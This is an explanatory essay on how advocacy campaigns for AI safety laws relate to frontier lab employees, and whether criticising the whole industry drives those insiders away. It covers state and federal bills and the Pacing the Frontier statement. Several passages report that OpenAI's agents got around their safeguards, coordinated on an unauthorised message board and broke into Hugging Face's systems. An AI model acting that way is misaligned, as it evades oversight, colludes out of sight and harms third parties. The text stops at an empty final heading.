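# Frontier AI lab employees as allies in campaigns for AI safety laws

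## Who the insiders are and what campaigns want from them

Since 2024, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly asked governments to regulate their industry. Some signed open letters. Others resigned and went to the press, or backed bills that their employers were lobbying against. Advocacy groups that want AI safety laws see these people as useful allies. But the groups also criticise the companies, often harshly, and advocates disagree about whether the criticism drives those allies away.

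AI safety laws here are laws that aim to prevent large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. The usual worries are that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carries out cyberattacks on infrastructure, or acts outside human control. The last worry has become much less hypothetical. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws responded to reports that OpenAI's agents had got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

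### Frontier labs and the people in them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, which they usually base on computing power and money. California's current law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it singles out "large" developers, whose yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million (law firm McGuireWoods, 2025, *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*).

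An insider is a current or former employee of a frontier lab. Current employees know what the lab is doing now, but they risk their jobs if they speak out. Former employees can usually speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date, and some have signed non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the employer, often as a condition of keeping pay or shares.

Insiders also have different jobs. Research staff design and train the models, so it is hard for opponents of a bill to dismiss them with the common claim that its supporters do not understand the technology. Researchers with scarce skills can also find work at a rival lab, which probably makes it easier for them to disagree with their employer in public.

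Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study how to keep them under human control, and help write the internal rules that the company promises to follow. Their work is the closest to the content of the bills, since much of what legislators propose would turn such rules into legal duties. Their jobs can be at risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

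Executives differ from other employees because they decide the company's position and direct its lobbyists. An executive's public call for caution, even a sincere one, may give a campaign little idea of which side the company will take on a particular clause. Last September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could threaten human existence. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In mid-October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress.

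### What an insider can give a campaign

A legislative campaign is organised work by advocacy groups to get a particular bill passed, strengthened or signed. Insiders can help in several ways, some of which burden them much more than others.

- A signature. An employee statement is a public text that insiders sign in a personal capacity. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed one that asked for stronger protection for staff who raise concerns. Pacing the Frontier, a statement of July 2026, drew more than 1,300 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, by the count of the Office of Rep. Whitesides.
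- Testimony. Members of a committee can ask a witness what they saw and when, which they cannot do with a name on a list. The answers go on the public record.
- Technical advice to the people drafting a bill. This is the least visible form of help, and it can matter a lot, since bills on frontier AI turn on technical definitions. California's legislators, for example, had to decide how much extra training turns a copy of somebody else's model into a new model with a new responsible developer. (They settled on 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.) The federal SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would let the government limit how fast the capabilities of a lab's models grow, and such a limit only works if someone can measure the growth. Representative Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said in November that they were still seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders",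 as quoted in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- Disclosure of facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in 2024 and then alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in breach of OpenAI's internal safety rules. Kokotajlo argued that a bill then before the California legislature would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. People who disclose facts of this kind have the greatest need for a whistleblower protection, a legal rule that bars an employer from punishing staff who report certain dangers or violations.
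- A donation, either to an advocacy group or to a candidate who sponsors safety bills. Some lab employees hold stock options worth millions of dollars, so a handful of donors could make a real difference to a small organisation.

Other supporters of a bill also pass insiders' accounts on to lawmakers. In August 2024, four senior academics wrote to California's leaders to back that same bill. Their letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), argued for the bill's whistleblower provisions by citing accounts of "reckless" development from employees at some frontier companies. The four had great scientific standing, but they did not work inside the labs and could not have supplied that evidence themselves.

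Lawmakers have two main reasons to listen to insiders. First, insiders know things the public does not, and few legislators can judge the technology alone. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) admits to being "far from an expert" and describes four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers. Second, insiders may be speaking against their own interest, since a law that slows or burdens their company could lower the value of their shares.

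Owning shares can also make an employee less credible. A legislator may suspect that an employee with a large holding favours rules that a rich lab can afford and a small competitor cannot, or rules mild enough to reassure customers without changing much. Loyalty is another reason for doubt, because someone who likes their colleagues and believes in the company's mission may sincerely judge its conduct too generously.

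### The bills and laws at issue

The bill that Kokotajlo and the academics supported was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, along with some large modifications of those models. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and be able to shut the model down completely. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something of similar gravity. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty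 could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote to lawmakers against the bill, and OpenAI came out against it in August 2024. Anthropic offered its support if Wiener made several changes, including dropping a proposed state agency, the Frontier Models Division, which the final text replaced with a nine-member board. The state Senate approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, the legislature gave its final approval at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security", but he agreed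 with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator. It has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, will impose broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require third-party safety audits.

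Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues report. Three more ambitious proposals were pending in early December, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised since its bipartisan introduction in July, would set no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three.
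- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced in the first week of December, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

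Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so state campaigns would still have a purpose if one passed.

### Two ways to criticise a lab

Campaigners for these bills need to explain why companies should not simply regulate themselves, which is difficult to do without criticising anyone. But they can choose whom they criticise and for what.

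An industry-wide attack is campaign messaging that condemns all frontier labs together as reckless or untrustworthy. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, joined Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and others in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. "Leading AI companies have now broken the public trust time and again," they wrote, adding that the labs could not be trusted to set the rules that protect public safety (ARI 2026). The letter is fairly polite for an attack, since the signatories call American labs global leaders in innovation and describe their recent voluntary commitments as a step forward. But they name no company or particular decision, so an employee of any leading lab, even one who agrees with every demand in the letter, has reason to feel included in the accusation.

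Targeted criticism is aimed at a specific act by a named company, which leaves the company's staff room to agree. Hashim's article on Anthropic's draft bill is an example, although it was written by a journalist, not a campaign group. Hashim criticizes one document, which he thinks reads as though Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. The charge is serious, and arguably more wounding than anything in the letter to the Senate. Still, an Anthropic employee could accept all of it, press colleagues for a stronger draft and continue to believe that the company's work is worthwhile.

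An employee might take some messages as either a rebuke or an invitation. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) responded to the OpenAI incidents by criticising the "breakneck pace" of the labs' race, without singling out any company. They also appealed to the labs' technical expertise and asked them to negotiate an agreement, verifiable by outsiders, on the speed of development.

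Campaigns that attack the whole industry may drive away the insiders whose help they want. On one view they do, and campaigners should criticize only particular companies for particular acts. On the other view, insiders who care about safety will support a good bill whatever campaigners say about their employers, and openly criticizing every lab creates pressure that gentler methods cannot. On this second view, a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members change the level of support for its moderates, might add to that pressure.

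## The case for sparing the industry as a whole

Most people who want campaigners to spare the industry as a whole share the campaigners' fears about AI and object only to the tactic. They have made their case mainly in blog posts and forum threads. These often discuss public pressure on AI companies in general and only sometimes discuss laws, so readers have to piece together the full argument from several of them.

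*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, made an early version of this case. It considered what would happen if people worried about AI shamed the companies that build it, as climate activists shame oil companies. The writer expected the campaign to do most harm to the companies "most capable of feeling shame", which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If employees there grumbled and quit, the technological lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce.

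The worry about handing over the lead is much weaker when the campaign is for a law, because a law also binds the labs that are behind. The point about shame still applies. The staff who mind most when someone calls their lab reckless are probably the ones who already worry about safety, and they are also the most likely to sign something.

### The argument step by step

Applied to a bill, the argument runs like this:

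- Few insiders are willing to help in public. Lawmakers find them credible, and a campaign cannot easily replace them.
- Insiders identify with their colleagues, and often with their company's mission.
- A message that calls every lab reckless takes in those colleagues. An insider who signs or testifies alongside the people spreading it therefore feels disloyal.
- Some insiders stay away for this reason, and the campaign loses its best witnesses.
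- That loss is greater than whatever the harsh message gains among voters, journalists and legislators.

All but the last of these steps are testable claims of fact. A group organising an employee statement could, for example, send it to a mailing list with a cover note that condemns the industry for a random half of the recipients and a neutral note for the rest, then compare the number of signatures. The last step is partly a judgement about what the campaign needs. A safety researcher's testimony may help more than thousands of phone calls from voters when a committee is arguing over a technical definition, but it helps much less when a bill is stuck because few voters have heard of it.

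The best evidence on scarcity comes from Curi (2026), *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Top machine-learning researchers are in such short supply that competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. Researchers and other employees at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies also told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash against AI, and campaigners who attack the industry could fairly count this as evidence for their approach.

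Even if a lab would struggle to replace a researcher, a campaign might easily find another witness. A launch-day copy of the Pacing the Frontier signatures (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes 867 people who gave their names and 267 who withheld them, all of them possible allies. But signing a statement that your chief executive has also signed is much easier than telling a committee that your employer is wrong about a bill, and probably far fewer insiders would testify that way.

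There is some direct evidence that insiders identify with their company's mission. In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *safety researchers should take public stance*, one OpenAI employee agreed that the danger from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, was well worth worrying about. They felt good about speeding up OpenAI's work, because the technology helps people, and opposed any pause, but would "happily support" banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. A campaigner who condemns all such work as reckless is asking this employee to give up a belief about their own job before the two can agree on a law, even though their views on the law itself may already be close.

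Loyalty to colleagues can also help a critic. Curi reports that after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several people who still worked there endorsed Coxon's concerns about its safety practices. They were supporting a former colleague, and they and Coxon all knew the company from the inside. If the loyalty argument is right, they would have responded less warmly to the same criticism from an outside group, but the episode cannot settle that because no outside group made the same criticism to them.

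An extreme example illustrates the claim that harsh words drive insiders away. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for society to shame and ostracise people who work at AI companies, including those who work on safety there. Miller still hoped to win some of them over after months of shame, when they could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the intended targets, doubted that the tactic would work and said the thread gave no reason to interact with people who held such views.

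That reply is weaker evidence about ordinary campaigning than it may seem. The thread had turned to Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in which the researcher had lost much of their extended family, and the researcher objected to the Nazi comparisons. The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and others sent to the Senate contains nothing like them. But the researcher also made a broader objection, that radicals often hurt the causes they support, including animal rights and climate policy.

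Other forum writers have tried to explain why insults backfire. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) argues that people who see each other as enemies stop looking for arrangements that would suit both. One commenter added that researchers who do not think of themselves as evil are unlikely to take advice about risk from people who call them evil. Another suggested that critics should attack people's actions rather than their character, because people who accept that they are bad may feel free to behave worse. Similarly, a commenter in Miller's thread said it is fair to call the work or the company's goal evil, but that calling the person evil makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. These explanations are plausible, but none of the writers measured the effects they describe.

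### What insiders say about tone

The best-documented reasons for joining a campaign come from people who signed Pacing the Frontier. The signatories asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development, if necessary, and blamed competitive pressure for the speed of the race. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected several of their explanations in a newsletter post, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

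Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the letter the first of its sort that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government to do something the labs could not do on their own. McCoy opposes stopping AI development, and promised followers who want it to go faster that any pause would not last forever if McCoy could help it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reasoned that a change of pace would be hard to coordinate and would need preparation, so having the option was obviously good. Nanda was also glad that people across the labs agreed.

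None of the three gives politeness as a reason. They liked the modest request, and McCoy liked that the signatories had addressed it to the government. But the statement was also gentle towards the companies, so it is hard to know how much its tone mattered. Nanda's pleasure at the consensus comes closest to the loyalty argument, since people who sign alongside their own executives and their rivals' staff are hardly betraying anyone.

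Other signatories were reluctant, and it would not have taken much to lose them. Their comments, in akrolsmir's copy, include "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" from Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI. He firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, and is wary of what governments might do with powerful AI. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, objected that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power in a few hands, and signed partly to avoid a bad mechanism being invented in a crisis.

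Mowshowitz makes the same point about the word "stop". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the race towards superintelligence, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. He would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that version and was sad not to see it, but he judged that "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories and supported the milder text.

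Mowshowitz gives no count, so this is one well-informed observer's estimate, but it fits what others heard. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote that most signatories Ball knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

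This is better evidence for making modest demands than for being kind to companies. McCoy disagrees with stopping, and so would have turned down a letter that called for a stop, however warmly it described OpenAI. A campaign could pair a modest bill with harsh words about the labs, or a demanding bill with kind ones, and we can learn little from the Pacing signatures about how insiders would respond to either.

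Some insiders do not mind harsh language about the industry, since they use it themselves. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, commented that building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Both signed under their own names. Many people will say things about their own employer that they would resent hearing from a stranger, but the comments suggest that insiders may object to an industry-wide attack less because of its severity than because of who is making it.

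### Restraint towards every lab

Campaigners who apply the argument strictly avoid harsh criticism of any lab. This was close to the AI safety movement's usual practice for years. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, advocates worked mostly behind the scenes, with jobs in safety research at the labs, in government, or at think tanks where they could lobby for caution.

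Anton Leicht, a policy writer, makes a related argument about laws. In remarks that Transformer quoted in *Government control of AI has begun*, Leicht warned that drawing public attention to AI policy makes its politics more volatile, and that some advocates have set off "a dynamic they can no longer control". Leicht is mainly concerned about the politics, not the feelings of lab staff, but a campaign that heeded the warning would still sound much like one designed to keep insiders comfortable.

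The argument inside the labs for staying quiet is that speaking out could reduce an employee's influence. In the LessWrong discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined to call publicly for a halt to AI development. The researcher did not think a ban was politically achievable and expected a prominent public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce the researcher's influence. The researcher thought an internal memo would probably do more. The researcher also complained that the original post treated the labs as more alike than they are, and many employees could say the same of an industry-wide attack.

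The main objection came in the same discussion, from a participant who had written a book in favour of a global ban. This person argued that policymakers do not know whether the race to superintelligence and its dangers are real, partly because people at the labs never say the world would be better off without it. Several elected officials had responded this way in conversation. If everyone inside the labs behaves as if the situation were normal, officials will reasonably conclude that it is.

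The DeepMind researcher conceded that a listener who took a careful interview for the researcher's full opinion might draw the wrong conclusions, and called this a real drawback, though one worth accepting. The researcher also pointed out that many safety staff do not want a ban, so their failure to call for one hides nothing. That is a good answer for an individual employee, but it does not help a campaign much, because a campaign has to persuade lawmakers that the current arrangements are inadequate. A group that will not criticise any lab has to argue for binding rules without explaining why the labs' voluntary ones fall short, while the companies' lobbyists tell the same lawmakers that the voluntary ones are working.

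Even without comment, an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems is criticism of a named company for a particular act, so in practice a strict campaign that wants to inform lawmakers will drift towards the looser version.

### Naming companies and courting their staff

The looser version allows targeted criticism, even if severe, but avoids condemning the industry or its employees as a group. The Midas Project, a watchdog that Tyler Johnston founded in 2024 after working for the animal welfare charity The Humane League, is an example. Its first campaign demanded that Cognition, a small company that makes an AI coding agent, test the agent for dangerous capabilities. In an EA Forum discussion of the campaign, *Is there a reason it's impossible to find out who is involved*, Johnston explained that Cognition was well behind on safety and too small to ignore the pressure.

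A commenter there argued that AI companies probably fear losing employees to competitors much more than food companies do, so a campaign might do well to appeal to employees, "although probably not picking on individuals", and to present the company's faults to regulators and investors. Johnston accepted the advice.

In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project released the OpenAI Files, a report on OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of repeatedly lying to board members and refusing to invest in product safety (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Johnston argued that OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave it a legal duty to humanity. Employees who had joined OpenAI because of its mission could agree with Johnston entirely, since the complaint was that the company was abandoning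 that mission, and so their loyalty helps the campaign.

A year later Johnston praised the staff who had signed Pacing the Frontier, telling Nolan that people should take such wide agreement among bitter rivals as a warning. Encode AI, an advocacy group that began as a youth organisation and had publicly opposed OpenAI's restructuring, went further. It helped organise the statement with the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. More than 300 OpenAI employees signed on the first day. Encode's record evidently did not deter them, though they may not have known or cared who was behind the statement.

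Some of OpenAI's own researchers have also joined in criticism of a particular act. Curi reports that they openly criticised a pro-AI political group that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was funding, and that Brockman then dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. It is hard to imagine the same researchers endorsing a statement that nobody at a frontier lab deserves trust.

Targeted criticism has its own risks. In a 2024 funding request for The Midas Project, Johnston listed the arguments against giving it money, including the possibility that its work "polarizes staff at AI companies" and turns them against safety. Some institutional funders had found the group too adversarial to support. OpenAI later subpoenaed nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project. Johnston discusses the subpoenas in the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*.

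Pressure on a single company can also make it easy to reward the company for looking better without being better, as Johnston warns in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. Cognition may be an example, since it responded by publishing an acceptable use policy that Johnston did not consider enough. A legal duty is harder to satisfy just by looking better, which is a reason for watchdogs to take their findings to legislators as well as the public.

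The objection about misleading lawmakers applies here too, in a weaker form. If campaigners criticise only OpenAI, a legislator may conclude that the other labs are fine and that the remedy is to deal with OpenAI. But all the labs share the fault that worries many insiders most, which is the race itself. Campaigners could describe the race as a trap that no company can escape on its own, as the Pacing signatories did. They could also criticise each lab in turn for its own acts, which would give lawmakers a fuller picture. But an employee who reads one criticism after another may eventually see them as an attack on the whole industry, however carefully the campaigners chose their targets.

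## The case for criticising every lab openly

Some campaigners are willing to offend lab employees. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. PauseAI US, a grassroots group, wants an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development until it is safe to continue. Others ask only for enforceable rules. They all believe that the labs in general are at fault, and that hiding this would hurt a campaign more than offending some lab employees.

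### If every lab is racing, say so

A campaigner who criticises one lab for something every lab does gives a false picture, even if every sentence is accurate. PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job* therefore quotes OpenAI's aim of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and describes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as racing toward the same goal.

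Insiders seldom deny that there is a race. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed Pacing the Frontier, called it a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Protesters use such admissions. Michaël Trazzi, an organiser of a march on the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, told reporters that the labs' own chief executives say the risk is real (Futurism).

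So the dispute is mainly about whether the race is a trap that has caught well-meaning companies or a sign that none of them deserves trust. The fact that they are all racing fits either reading, so campaigners who want lawmakers to accept the harsher one need evidence of how the companies have behaved. Senator Bernie Sanders supplied some in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which Mowshowitz reprinted in August. Sanders called their behaviour "absurd, irresponsible and extremely dangerous". He also quoted each company's earlier promise to pause or stop work if the danger became too great, and told all three to keep their word. The letter harshly attacks three labs at once, but anyone can check its criticism of each company separately.

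Claims about motives are harder to check. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, often makes them. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a grantmaking organisation for Anthropic in 2025, Elmore called him a sellout. She told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that ignoring a motive just because the person would deny it is "toxic charity". Shapira, a member of her group, replied that some of her guesses are bound to be wrong, and that the anger they cause distracts people from her better point that taking the job may itself be wrong.

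Opponents of regulation treat people who sign statements in a similar way. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) complains about critics who assume that signatories want to capture the regulators or advertise their products. He signed, and believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. Lab employees will probably react the same way when a safety campaigner guesses at the motives of people they know. Candour justifies describing what the labs do much better than it justifies speculating about why their staff do it.

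### Soares on the July statement

Nate Soares of MIRI made the most detailed case for candour in his clause-by-clause criticism of the statement Pacing the Frontier. He judged it decent "by the standards of 2024" but still "softpedaling". Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the statement, published the criticism with his own replies.

| Wording in the statement | Soares's criticism | Mowshowitz's reply |
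|---|---|---|
| A better future is possible, "but that outcome is not guaranteed" | Experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Engineers would close a bridge with such odds at once. | Agrees that this is the most soft-pedalled sentence, though he understands why. |
| "To realize AI's potential" | Treats AI as a good thing that needs a little care, when it is closer to an explosive. | Too harsh, but right in direction. He would have preferred "potential upside". |
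| Time to "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of recent hacking incidents, while signatories may mean AI that replaces humanity. | The ambiguity is deliberate, and correct. |
| "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | These achieve little once AI is rapidly improving itself, and they make the problem look manageable. | They help somewhat. The statement presents them as necessary, not as sufficient. |
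| "Building on work already underway" to monitor releases | Pretends that the labs have things under control. | It is mainly a pitch to the White House, which already has such a policy. |
| Tools to "pace" AI development | A decent request, weakened by a vague verb. | A very strong choice of word. |

Soares also had praise. He called the sentence about AI research accelerating beyond human control solid, and he thanked the organisers for their effort.

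Soares and Mowshowitz largely agree about the danger, and Mowshowitz defends the wording of most clauses as a way to win signatures or official support. Their exchange over "emerging risks" matters most for a campaign. If the signatories mean extinction but a senator thinks the phrase refers to hacking, the senator misses their warning. But people with different fears can agree on the same next step, and vague wording lets them take it together.

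Drake Thomas of Anthropic is an example of both effects. Thomas was very happy to sign the statement and thought its text was close to the best possible for such wide agreement. But in a comment Mowshowitz later published, Thomas put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, which readers could not have guessed from the statement.

Soares criticised only the text and "the field at large", which he said must do better, and did not question the signatories' sincerity. A campaigner can therefore criticise every lab bluntly without insulting its employees, although some of them may not notice the difference.

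### Voters and lawmakers outnumber insiders

Legislators pass laws, and they depend on voters, who far outnumber researchers at frontier labs. On this argument, a campaign should choose the message that moves the public, even if it annoys a few thousand lab employees in San Francisco and London. PauseAI writes on its page that the labs will not slow down on their own and that "public pressure is what changes that".

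Elmore moved from San Francisco to Washington for this reason. Her group used to protest outside company offices, but now it mainly helps constituents talk to their elected representatives. She told Shapira that between 60% and 80% of the public support its platform, depending on the question. She named no poll, and legislators can't tell from a favourable survey answer whether the person will vote on the issue.

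The letter that ARI and its partners sent to the Senate on 16 September shows how a broad coalition uses distrust of the labs. Twenty organisations signed it, including consumer groups and the Institute for Family Studies. Most of the signatories do not need lab staff for their other work. They cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. They wrote that the companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether the labs were keeping their own safety commitments.

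The signatories described their demands as a minimum:

- Government, "not AI companies", should set safety standards for advanced AI, and the standards should be mandatory and enforceable.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, including before a company puts them to use internally.
- Federal law should set a floor for the states and leave them free to go further.

The first demand contradicted a position common in Congress. Days earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe (Hendrix, 2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*). A lawmaker who agrees with Johnson needs a reason to think the companies will fail, and distrust of them provides one.

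Competition between labs is another argument for regulation. A company with good intentions may still cut corners when a rival is about to overtake it, so even a trustworthy lab needs rules that bind its competitors. The coalition could have made the same demand on that argument alone, and more employees would probably have felt able to agree with it. Its treatment of whistleblowers also suggests that insiders were not its main audience. The signatories used whistleblowers' accounts as evidence but left whistleblower protections out of their minimum demands, listing them among other measures that deserve attention.

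Distrust of the labs does not always lead people to support regulation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, responded to Dario Amodei's September essay by telling the labs to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel and questioned the independence of their evaluators. He also rejected a regulatory approval process, because he thought companies that release dangerous models already face product liability and the loss of customers. Safety campaigners could make some of the same criticisms of the whole industry, but Sacks used them to argue against the kind of law that many campaigners want. A campaign that persuades voters that the labs lie also has to persuade them that the labs' requests for regulation are sincere.

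The breadth argument also doesn't establish whether attacking all the labs works better than attacking one. A specific account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face may move voters more than a general charge against the industry. A campaign could test this fairly cheaply by showing different messages to random groups of voters and asking each group about the same bill.

Even campaigners who rely on public anger use the insiders' authority. In his letter, Sanders cited those behind the July statement as "the very people building this technology" and said that they wanted a "pause button". This overstated their request, since Dean Ball and others wanted a much milder slowdown. Sanders did not need the signatories' goodwill, because their words were already public. But he may need it next time, and employees who see a senator exaggerate their position may hesitate to sign again.

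### The insiders worth having

Supporters of harsh criticism often reply that it alienates only insiders whose help they don't need. Elmore, for example, told Shapira that people who are really good will care more about what happens to the world than about having been insulted. She said that insiders recite a practised justification for their jobs when she approaches them politely, and she hopes that shame will make them examine it.

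Some insiders do fit her description. When signing the July statement, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jacob Coxon went further after leaving Anthropic. He was among more than 100 people who protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

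However, the selection argument easily becomes circular. If the insiders "worth having" are those who do not mind the criticism, no number of departures could count against the tactic. To avoid this, a campaign would have to decide beforehand which insiders it needs, based on what they know and how far lawmakers will believe them. It could then ask how many of them share the criticism.

The OpenAI employee who felt good about speeding up the company's work also favoured a ban on dangerous superintelligence, and could be valuable to a campaign for such a ban. Carlsmith is a harder case for Elmore. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, he wrote that companies like Anthropic are building technology that has a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. He joined Anthropic anyway, and explained his reasons and his views on safety-minded people at frontier labs in *Leaving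 Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Elmore thought his awareness of the danger made his decision worse. A legislative campaign might instead see him as a credible witness who already accepts most of its claims about the danger.

Insiders can share a campaign's fears without agreeing on who is to blame. Thomas's estimate of 40% is much more pessimistic than anything in ARI's letter, but we can't infer from it whether Thomas considers Anthropic reckless. Many employees think that AI is extremely dangerous and that their own lab is the best hope of handling it. These are the employees an attack on the whole industry is most likely to alienate from a campaign, and the selection argument does not show that they are few.

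Elmore's own experience also counts against her prediction. She told Shapira that she had been surprised when Mowshowitz took offence at three posts in which she accused him of gushing about Anthropic. According to Shapira, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 70%, higher than Elmore's own estimate of 50 to 60%, but he still minded how she spoke to him. The parallel is only rough, because he does not work for a lab and her remarks were about him personally.

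### Resign or sign

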